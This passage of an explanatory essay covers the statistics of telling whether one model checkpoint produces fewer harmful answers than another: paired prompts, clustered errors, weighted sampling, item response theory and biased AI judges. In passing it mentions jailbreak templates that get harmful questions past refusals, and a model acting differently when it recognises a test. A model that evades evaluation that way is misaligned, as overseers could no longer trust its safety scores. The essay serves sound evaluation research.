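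To estimate how much prompt noise a gap contains, an evaluator needs at least two answers per prompt and a correction for answer noise. Averages of K answers still contain some answer noise, so their variance overstates the prompt noise. In the worked case with ten answers per prompt, that variance is 0.0031, about fourteen times the true prompt noise of 0.000225. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the estimated answer noise divided by K. In a test on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting the correction made the estimate of prompt noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

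Zhou and colleagues found that repetition gains little, which seems to contradict Wang. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, all five times on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. But these figures are for single scores, which contain all of the prompt noise that pairing partly removes. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. On one programming test, Wang found more prompt noise than answer noise at temperature 0.2, but less at 0.8.

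Zhou and colleagues also show the error caused by treating repeated answers as separate prompts. Each model gave 495 answers to 99 problems under the main set of instructions. An interval that counted these as 495 independent results was about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about problems of this kind, and about twice as wide as needed for conclusions about these 99 problems alone.

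All of these are capability tests, and results for rare harms may differ. A model may refuse most harmful requests almost every time, so nearly all the noise comes from a few weak spots. Developers also train new checkpoints to fix particular failures, which can make B much safer on some prompts and slightly worse on others. That would raise the prompt noise in the gap and make repetition less useful than Wang's results suggest.

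*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying with the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Using a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. That makes sense for classifying individual prompts, but one answer per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of an average rate. Labelling each prompt by the majority of three answers would distort the rates. In the worked case, it would turn 2.0% and 1.5% into about 1.0% and 0.6%.

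*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, before and after several kinds of safety training, using eight answers to each of the same 200 prompts. The original model gave unsafe output 15.44% of the time. The paper's own training method lowered this to 9.94%, a fall of 5.5 points with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 7.6. The rate for a version trained with GRPO, a common alternative, was 15.25%, only 0.19 points lower than the original, with an interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.6.

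The evaluator calculated these intervals by resampling whole prompts 5,000 times, keeping every model's answers to each prompt together. This preserves the correlation between repeated answers and the benefit of pairing. The interval for GRPO implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If they had treated the 1,600 answers from each model as independent and ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points. Even the smaller standard error is nearly twice the gap between A and B.

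### Prompt families

A prompt family is a group of prompts made from one template or request, such as 25 harmful questions inside the same fictional story. If the story gets one question past a checkpoint's refusals, it will probably get others past too, so the 25 results tend to be correlated.

Suppose a family has m prompts, each score has variance v, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the family's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

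mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the prompts were unrelated. Repeated answers to one prompt follow the same rule, so the same expression appears in the formula for converting repeated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones.

Kaur shows how quickly the design effect grows with family size. At a correlation of only 0.1, it is 1.9 with ten prompts per family and 3.4 with 25. If A's 2,000 prompts came from 80 families of 25 with that correlation, they would carry as much information as about 590 unrelated prompts, and the standard error of A's rate would be 0.58 points instead of 0.31.

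Correlations between related prompts vary widely in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured them on two capability tests. The first uses school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates, because the correlation within a template was about 0.74. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the right value only about half the time. In the second test, software tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.03. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Prompt families built around a jailbreak may be closer to the mathematics templates, but an evaluator has to measure their correlation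 to find out.

Clustered standard errors take families into account without assuming one value of ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each family, and squares the family totals:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared family totals)/n.

If scores in a family move together, their deviations add up before the squaring and the clustered standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller calculated clustered errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. The ordinary error could also be too small for a safety test that translates the same harmful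 requests into several languages.

This method needs a reasonable number of families. Qiu also tried resampling whole families, which is closely related to using clustered errors. The resulting 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that clustered normal intervals fail in small samples. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With data from only 15 other mathematics questions, this raised coverage on the concentrated tests to 93–98%.

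### Families in a paired comparison

When A and B answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on related prompts. Suppose again that both checkpoints fail on 25 prompts, A alone fails on 15 and B alone on 5, and that the 2,000 prompts form 80 families of 25.

If the 25 shared failures all belong to one family and each of the other failures is in its own family, A's rate has a large clustered standard error of 1.2 points, because another set of templates could easily have contained two such families or none. But both checkpoints score the same on every prompt in that family, so the standard error of the gap stays at 0.22 points.

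Now suppose that the 15 prompts on which only A fails all belong to one family. The clustered standard error of the gap rises to 0.76 points, which is larger than the gap. Even that figure is rough, because one family supplies nearly all of the difference. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.04, because it treats the 20 discordant prompts as independent. The evaluator has found only that B resists one template that A doesn't and has five scattered new failures.

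Safety training could easily produce this pattern, because fixing one jailbreak changes the results for every prompt built on it. The evaluator therefore can't assume that pairing removes the effect of families, and should calculate clustered standard errors from the differences. If each prompt has several answers, the evaluator averages them before grouping the prompts by family.

Families of related prompts also increase the number of prompts needed. If the discordant share is 1.5%, comparing A and B requires about 4,700 unrelated shared prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a family, it requires about 16,000. Writing new templates is usually a better use of effort than writing more variations on the old ones.

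### Harmful prompts or harmful answers

When a model answers each prompt several times, an evaluator can count either harmful answers or prompts that drew at least one, and the two counts support different claims. In the Claude 2 result that Kaur revisits, each of 328 prompts had five responses, or 1,640 in all. Gizmodo described the result as a harmful response in four of 328 cases. That is 1.2% of prompts, but a reader could easily take it to mean 1.2% of responses.

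The card therefore supports a claim about the share of such prompts that get a harmful response when the model answers each one five times. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses. The card reports that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so the true share is probably between these two figures.

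Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, because users receive responses. The rate per prompt is more informative about an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Kaur asks developers to publish the unit they counted, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses, so that others can check either claim.

The unit also changes the comparison between checkpoints. In the worked case with five answers per prompt, A gives at least one harmful answer on 6.7% of prompts and B on 5.6%. The gap grows from 0.5 to about 1.2 percentage points, but B's rate is 17% lower than A's instead of 25% lower. Detecting the difference takes about 2,800 prompts, compared with 1,880 when the evaluator averages the five answers, because a prompt with one harmful answer counts the same as a prompt with five.

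## Choosing prompts and scores that reveal rare differences

Most of the 2,000 prompts don't help show which checkpoint is safer, because both checkpoints answer them harmlessly every time. An evaluator who could recognise these prompts in advance could save a lot of work by leaving most of them out. But choosing prompts based on a model's past failures can also make equally safe checkpoints appear to differ in safety.

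### Testing only the prompts that can fail

Take again the case in which a tenth of the prompts are risky. A fails on them 20% of the time and B 15% of the time, and neither ever fails on the rest. If the evaluator knew which prompts were risky and tested only those, each checkpoint would need

n = 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 900

answers, instead of the 10,800 needed with separate prompts from the whole mix. A random set of 10,800 prompts contains about 1,080 risky ones, so most of the saving comes from skipping the other 9,700. The rest comes from removing the prompt noise that separate random sets add.

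Prompts on which both checkpoints always fail are equally useless, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a prompt informative. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical attacks. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with the safe model. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time against the safe model, even five failed attempts in a row are only 7.6 times as likely with the safe model.

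### Weighting the sample back to an overall rate

Testing only risky prompts gives a gap of 5 points, which applies to those prompts alone. To recover the overall rate, the evaluator divides the prompts into groups, called strata, and weights each group's rate by its share of the full mix:

overall rate = W₁ × rate in group 1 + W₂ × rate in group 2.

Here W₁ is 0.1 and W₂ is 0.9, so A's overall rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2.0%, and B's is 1.5%. The variance of the gap uses the squares of the same weights:

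variance of the gap = W₁² × v₁/n₁ + W₂² × v₂/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts and v₁ and v₂ the variances of the difference on a single prompt. With 900 risky prompts, the standard error is 0.1 × √(0.2875/900) = 0.18 points.

The second group adds nothing to this error only because the example assumes that neither checkpoint fails there. That assumption is dangerous because the training that made B safer on risky prompts may have created failures elsewhere. If B now fails on 1% of the other prompts, its overall failure rate is 1.5% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.4%, which is higher than A's. A test of risky prompts alone would still show B ahead by 5 points.

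A smaller sample of the other prompts guards against this. B would lose its lead if it newly failed on more than 0.5/0.9 = 0.56% of them. By the rule of three, the evaluator can rule that out with 95% confidence if B answers about 540 of them and every answer is harmless. This brings the total to 1,440 prompts, compared with 9,100 shared prompts from the whole mix. Each of the 540 represents many more prompts than a risky one does, so one harmful answer among them adds 0.17 points to B's overall rate, which is a third of B's lead and fifteen times what a harmful answer to a risky prompt adds.

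The saving shrinks quickly if the other prompts are not quite safe. For a fixed total, the estimate of the gap is most precise when the number of prompts in each group is proportional to W × √v. Suppose each checkpoint also fails, by chance, on 0.1% of the other prompts. The best split is then about three of them for every four risky ones, and reaching 80% power takes about 2,800 prompts, compared with 9,700 drawn from the whole mix. This reduces the saving from tenfold to three-and-a-half-fold.

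### Finding the risky prompts

Evaluators have to guess which prompts are risky, for example from their policy area or the results of older checkpoints. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that grouping prompts helps little when the groups are only weakly related to failures. The alternative is importance sampling, which gives each prompt its own chance of selection. If a prompt makes up a share p of the full mix and q of the sample, its result gets the weight p/q. Neither method is always better, but importance sampling works well when failures are rare and the risk scores are reliable.

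In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn the sampling probabilities from failures. They used school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can vary. On one problem, about 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts with random variants, shifts towards values that appear in failures, repeats this ten times and then reweights the results. It always draws part of the sample from the original mix, so it can still find failures that involve other values. If that part is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

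The savings over uniform sampling ranged from none to 156-fold, and most were more than twofold. The 156-fold saving came from counting a failure only when a majority vote of 16 answers was wrong. With votes of four answers, the same model and problem gave almost no saving. Voting filters out chance failures and leaves those that the prompt determines. A harmful-output rate counts every answer, so an evaluator should expect smaller savings where chance causes many of the failures. The evaluator also needs to learn the probabilities from both checkpoints' failures, because a sample built around checkpoint A's failures would measure checkpoint B's new failures poorly.

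### Prompts kept because A failed on them

Past failures are the most obvious source of risky prompts, but using them carelessly makes the new checkpoint look much safer than it is. Suppose nothing has changed between checkpoints A and B, and both fail 20% of the time on the risky tenth. A answers 2,000 prompts and fails on 40. The evaluator then runs B on only those 40, and B fails on about 8, so it seems to have fixed 80% of A's failures. McNemar's test on the 32 discordant prompts, all of which only A failed, would give a p-value below one in a billion.

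If A answered the 40 prompts again, it would also fail on about 8. The evaluator kept the prompts on which A had happened to fail, which made A look worse than B. The evaluator can fix this by discarding the answers used for selection and drawing fresh ones from both checkpoints.

Fresh answers remove the effect of luck, but choosing prompts that A failed on before can still favour B. Suppose A and B have separate weak spots, each covering a tenth of the prompts. Each checkpoint fails 20% of the time in its own weak spot and never elsewhere, so both have an overall failure rate of 2.0%. A's 40 past failures all lie in A's weak spot, so on a fresh run of those prompts A fails on about 8 and B on none. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this bias in question sets that people had written to defeat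 a particular model. The sets lowered scores across models, but they lowered the targeted model's score disproportionately.

A newer model may have an advantage on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks because the company built them around earlier models' failures. To avoid this, an evaluator can select prompts from both checkpoints' failures and add a weighted sample of the remaining prompts.

That sample matters because one harmless answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. In the worked case, a first run of both checkpoints produces a failure on only about 64 of the 200 risky prompts. Even five answers from A to each prompt would reveal no failure on a third of the 200. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to predict which prompts can fail even though five answers showed no failure, using each prompt's wording and its similarity to other prompts.

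### Item response theory

Exam designers also want questions that separate candidates. Item response theory, which they developed for this purpose, describes each question, or item, by two numbers and each candidate by one. Applied to safety, the probability that a model answers an item safely is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's overall tendency to answer safely, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely, and that chance rises more steeply with θ when a is larger. The information an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest at P = 0.5. For the same a, an item that a model fails half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it fails 2% of the time.

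The fall from 2.0% to 1.5% divides the odds of a harmful answer by 1.34. If the odds fell by the same factor on prompts that A fails half the time, B would fail them 42.7% of the time, and about 740 answers per checkpoint would be enough to detect the difference. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's safety, which is false if B is safer than A on some kinds of prompts and less safe on others.

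The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a large study of this kind in August 2026. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items, dropping those that gave the same result for every model or no usable result. A single safety score described the models poorly. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

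The study also tested adaptive selection, which picks each item according to the model's earlier answers. On three benchmarks, estimates of the full score from about ten such items had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

These results concern total scores across very different models, and sibling checkpoints are harder to distinguish. A 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same developer. Yet the two models in each of those 41 pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 items.

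Some of that disagreement is noise. When the researchers retested the same model, its results changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the judge scored similarity to reference answers. If the remaining six benchmarks are as stable as the first, noise would explain about 320 of the 1,052 differences. The rest would be real differences in where the models fail, which a short test of overall safety misses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to monitor checkpoints but did not test this.

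Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small sets of items selected from ability tests rank similar models correctly. They called a ranking consistent if it matched the full benchmark's at least 80% of the time. With ten items from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, no selection method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart. Ranking models about 2 points apart often took 250 items, and A and B are only half a point apart. With 250 items, random selection did about as well as the other methods. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs were too close for a 25-item test to rank consistently.

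*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method separates models whose safety scores are near 100%. In one test of 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% corresponded to values of θ nearly five units apart. But those scores correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure, which a simple count already separates. Much of the apparent gain comes from the θ scale, which stretches differences between scores near 100%.

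They also caution that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on the models used to estimate them. Items that separate a weak model from a strong one may not separate closely related checkpoints, so a developer would do better to choose items using earlier checkpoints from the same line of training.

### Graded scores and refusal probabilities

A yes/no label doesn't record how harmful an answer is. Some benchmarks use a graded score instead, such as the three-level AIR-Bench scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). Suppose that, besides its 40 fully harmful answers, A gives 200 that score 0.5, while B gives 30 fully harmful answers and 150 that score 0.5. If A and B are tested on separate prompts, the gap between them is 1.2 standard errors when measured by fully harmful answers alone and 2.9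 when measured by average harm score.

The gain comes from counting partly harmful answers rather than from grading them. If the evaluator kept yes/no labels but counted every partly harmful answer as harmful, the gap would be 3.1 standard errors.

Average graded scores mislead when one checkpoint gives fewer partly harmful answers but more fully harmful ones. If A gives 40 fully harmful answers and 100 partly harmful ones, and B gives 50 and 40, B has the lower average score but more of the worst answers. This average counts two partly harmful answers as equal to one fully harmful answer, which is a value judgement. Graded labels can also be less reliable. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the automated judge agreed with people less often on a three-level scale than on a yes/no label, mainly because its middle category did not match theirs. The researchers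 therefore used only yes/no labels.

A developer can also read the probability of a refusal directly from the model instead of sampling answers. If the first word determines whether the model complies, its probability gives the same information as sampling unlimited answers to each prompt, so 71 shared prompts would be enough in the worked case. But a model may open with a refusal and then give harmful detail, or comply in a harmless way. If training has changed B's opening words more than the content of its answers, the refusal probability will overstate the improvement users get.

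Estimating the probability that a whole answer is harmful avoids this problem but takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) needs fewer because it applies importance sampling to the answers. For most StrongReject requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method has three steps:

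- Measure p for each query in a small test and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
- Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. By extreme value theory, the points should lie close to a straight line.
- Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter when a model receives far more queries.

On that line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the line gives 5.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.9 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2.1%.

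The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

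Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. That is a poor basis for comparing checkpoints, because the probability may differ only because B words a harmful answer differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their estimates were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

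These forecasts are too rough to distinguish A from B, because A's harmful-output rate is only 1.33 times B's. The closest Jones and colleagues came to such a comparison was forecasting which of two models would write the more effective attack with the same amount of compute. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts have no error ranges, and they assume that queries in use resemble those in the test. They also concern the riskiest query, and B could have a lower average rate than A but a worse riskiest query.

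Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address the comparison more directly. Their main example compares a base model with a version that had extra security training. Each typically produces no failures in 2,000 answers, and telling their failure rates apart by counting takes a few hundred thousand answers. The researchers instead reverse the change that training made to each token's probability, then exaggerate the reversed change until failures are common. One batch of 1,024 answers from this altered model contained 124 failures. The researchers use the number of failures and their token probabilities to estimate the failure rate and how fast it falls as they undo the exaggeration. They then extrapolate to both original models.

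Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. That is useful when training has made a failure ten times rarer, but too imprecise for comparing A and B. The method also requires the full token probabilities of both models. It is unsuitable for finding regressions because it exaggerates the reverse of the training change, which makes any failures introduced by training rarer.

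## Errors that do not cancel

The calculations so far assume that every label is right, that both checkpoints ran under the same conditions and that neither behaved differently because it recognised a test. If any of these assumptions is wrong, subtraction removes the resulting error only if it is the same size for both checkpoints, and using more prompts will not reduce the error that remains.

### What an imperfect judge does to a gap

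A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that it labels harmless. If a checkpoint's true harmful-output rate is p, the judge reports

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity).

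The last term is the same whatever p is. If the judge is equally accurate on both checkpoints' answers, that term cancels in the subtraction, leaving

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so J is 0.89. The judge catches 36 of the 40 harmful answers among A's 2,000 and wrongly flags about 20 of the 1,960 harmless ones. The table applies the sample-size formula for separate prompts to the measured rates.

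| Judge | A's measured rate | B's measured rate | Measured gap | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00% | 1.50% | 0.50 points | 10,800 |
| 90% sensitivity, no false alarms | 1.80% | 1.35% | 0.45 points | 12,000 |
| 99% specificity, no misses | 2.98% | 2.49% | 0.495 points | 17,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 2.78% | 2.34% | 0.445 points | 19,800 |

The measured gap shrinks by 11%, but the number of prompts needed rises by more than 80%. Most of the increase comes from false alarms, which make up over a third of the answers the judge flags for A and add variance without adding information about harm. When harm is rare, mislabelling one harmless answer in a hundred increases the number of prompts needed far more than missing one harmful answer in ten.

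### A judge that treats the checkpoints differently

Now let specificity fall to 98.5% on B's answers only. The judge wrongly flags about 30 of B's harmless answers instead of 20, and B's measured rate becomes

0.9 × 1.5% + 1.5% × 0.985 = 2.83%.

A's measured rate is still 2.78%, so B appears slightly worse even though its true rate is a quarter lower. A difference in specificity of 0.45 points is enough to erase B's measured advantage. Differences in sensitivity matter much less because they affect only the few harmful answers. If the judge caught all of B's harmful answers but only 90% of A's, B's measured rate would rise by 0.15 points.

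A larger test makes this kind of error more convincing. If the judge's specificity were 98% on B's answers and 99% on A's, 15,900 prompts per checkpoint would give an 80% chance of a significant result falsely indicating that B is worse. That is fewer than the 19,800 needed to detect that B is actually safer with a judge that is equally accurate on both checkpoints.

A change of style could easily cause such a difference. Suppose A refuses in two sentences, while B's newer training makes it explain each refusal by naming the drug, describing its effects on the body and suggesting where to get help. B's answers are just as harmless, but they contain more of the words found in harmful answers. B loses its lead if the judge wrongly marks just one in 200 of them as harmful.

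Some evidence suggests that wording alone can change labels. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had GPT-4o label answers written in Igbo, then label them again after machine translation into English. In one sample of 163 answers, the share labeled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. In a sample of 171 Swahili answers, it fell only slightly, from 49.7% to 49.1%. This evidence is indirect because machine translation can distort content as well as style. Rewriting one checkpoint's answers in the other's style would be a better test.

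A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is judging, even within one language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with a known answer key. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final choice, and had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but by the judge's raw labels it was 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

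A judge will probably treat neighbouring checkpoints more evenly than these models, which come from different developers. But the gap between A and B is also about a tenth the size of the gap lost here.

### Correcting the measured rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first equation for p. The result is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges:

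true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For A this gives (2.78% − 1%)/0.89 = 2.0%, which is the true rate. If the same error rates apply to both checkpoints, the corrected gap is the measured gap divided by J, or 0.445/0.89 = 0.5 points. The standard error grows by the same factor, to 0.56 points with 2,000 separate prompts per checkpoint, compared with 0.415 for a perfect judge. Because the correction doesn't recover any of the lost precision, the evaluator still needs 19,800 prompts.

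The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled. This is a serious weakness when harm is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar pairs of comments by different reviewers. The model correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, an estimated specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs.

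Suppose an evaluator tests the 99%-specific judge on 94 harmless answers. The corrected rate for A then depends on a handful of mistakes:

| Mistakes in 94 harmless answers | Estimated specificity | A's corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 0% |

The probability of no mistakes is 39%. If the evaluator uses one calibration set for both checkpoints and doesn't round negative rates up to zero before subtracting, most of this error cancels in the gap.

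Sharing a calibration set is risky because it assumes that the judge treats both checkpoints alike. On mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 0.3 points, about as close as A and B. Mistral Large's raw labels put Gemma 4.6 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates estimated on Qwen's answers alone, which increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. The correction divides any difference in how the judge treats the two models by J, so a weak judge makes the resulting error larger.

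Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing calibration. In the mathematics case, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference just included zero, so the check did not clearly rule out sharing. For A and B, an evaluator would need human labels on about 7,700 harmless answers from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in specificity between 99% and 98.5%.

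Calibrating each checkpoint separately removes the bias but adds variance. With 1,000 labelled harmless answers from each checkpoint, uncertainty in the two specificities alone gives the corrected gap a standard error of 0.49 points, however many answers the judge labels. On the mathematics questions, separate calibration moved the estimate to 3.7 points behind, with an interval from 17.6 points behind to 8.1 points ahead.

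*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to include calibration error in the interval, and proposes splitting the human labels between truly harmful and truly harmless answers in the ratio that makes the interval shortest. For a checkpoint like A, the best ratio is about 16 harmless answers for every harmful one, which is convenient because A produces only 40 harmful answers in 2,000.

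### Letting people label a random sample

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels differently. The judge labels every answer, people label a random sample of them, and the evaluator calculates for each checkpoint

estimated rate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

The judge's rate appears twice with opposite signs, so both its false alarms and its misses cancel within each checkpoint. The judge therefore need not be equally accurate on A and B. The last term only adjusts for a sample that happened to contain unusually many or few answers that the judge flags.

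The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. A common version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance. λ would be about 0.65 for A and close to zero for a useless judge, so with a useless judge the estimate would rest almost entirely on the people's rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't reduce its reliance on a poor judge in this way. It divides by J, so its estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

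If judge labels are free and the supply of answers is unlimited, telling A from B takes about 4,900 human labels per checkpoint, compared with 10,800 without the judge. If the judge's specificity on B's answers is 98.5%, about 5,300 are needed, and the estimate stays centred on the true gap. The judge saves about half the human work, which is useful but much less than developers hope for when they automate the labelling.

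On the mathematics questions, PPI++ with about 430 labelled answers per model put Gemma 0.7 points behind, with an interval from 5.0 points behind to 3.4 ahead. This was by far the best result with Mistral Large, but it was still too imprecise to resolve a half-point gap. On biology, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.2 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken the claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer. He also asks them to publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and to say which sources of randomness the final interval covers.

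Raw labels can give the right gap by accident. On engineering questions, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, underrated both models by about the same amount, and the measured gap of 1.2 points matched the true gap exactly. With Mistral Large as the judge, the measured gap on the same questions was 9.3 points.

### Human review of discordant prompts

Sending people only the prompts on which the judge gave the two checkpoints different labels reduces the amount of human review, since only those prompts contribute to the gap. The review should be blind, meaning that reviewers don't know which checkpoint produced each answer or how the judge labelled it. Otherwise, someone who expects the new checkpoint to be safer may be more lenient with its borderline answers.

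In the shared-prompt case, both checkpoints truly fail on 25 prompts, A alone fails on 15, and B alone fails on 5. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on both checkpoints, and its errors are independent, it will give the two answers different labels on about 61 prompts. The checkpoints truly differ on only about 18 of these. On 39 of the others, both answers are harmless and the judge has flagged one by mistake.

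Reviewing 61 pairs of answers removes those false alarms and cuts the standard error of the gap from 0.39 to 0.21 points, which is about what perfect labels would give. It also corrects the bias from unequal specificity. If the judge flags ten extra harmless answers from B, nearly all will be on prompts where it labelled A's answer harmless, so the reviewers will see and clear them.

The review covers only prompts on which the judge's labels differ, so it can't catch harm that the judge missed in both answers or in the only harmful one. If the judge misses harmful answers at random, the effect is small. About two of the 20 truly discordant prompts go unreviewed, and the estimated gap is 0.45 points instead of 0.5.

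A new kind of failure is more dangerous. Suppose B also starts giving 15 harmful answers in a technical style that the judge always labels harmless, on prompts that A answers safely. B now fails on 45 prompts and A fails on 40. The reviewers see none of the 15 and still conclude that B is safer.

To guard against this, reviewers can also read a random sample of the roughly 1,900 prompts on which the judge labelled both answers harmless. By the rule of three, they must check nearly 600 prompts and find no harmful answers to be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 1,900 have one. This is about ten times as much reading as the discordant prompts require.

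Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker in each of three languages score 400 answers on the same five-point scale as GPT-4o, without knowing which model had written them. The speakers' scores matched GPT-4o's exactly on 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. With only one reader per language, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4o's errors.

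### Changing the judge

If a conclusion depends on one judge's habits, a second judge may not support it. Nawal and colleagues compared two conditions on the same prompts and then labelled every answer again, which makes their study a useful test. They gave models a harmful request and a web page with relevant content in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and told them to answer either in English or in the language of the page.

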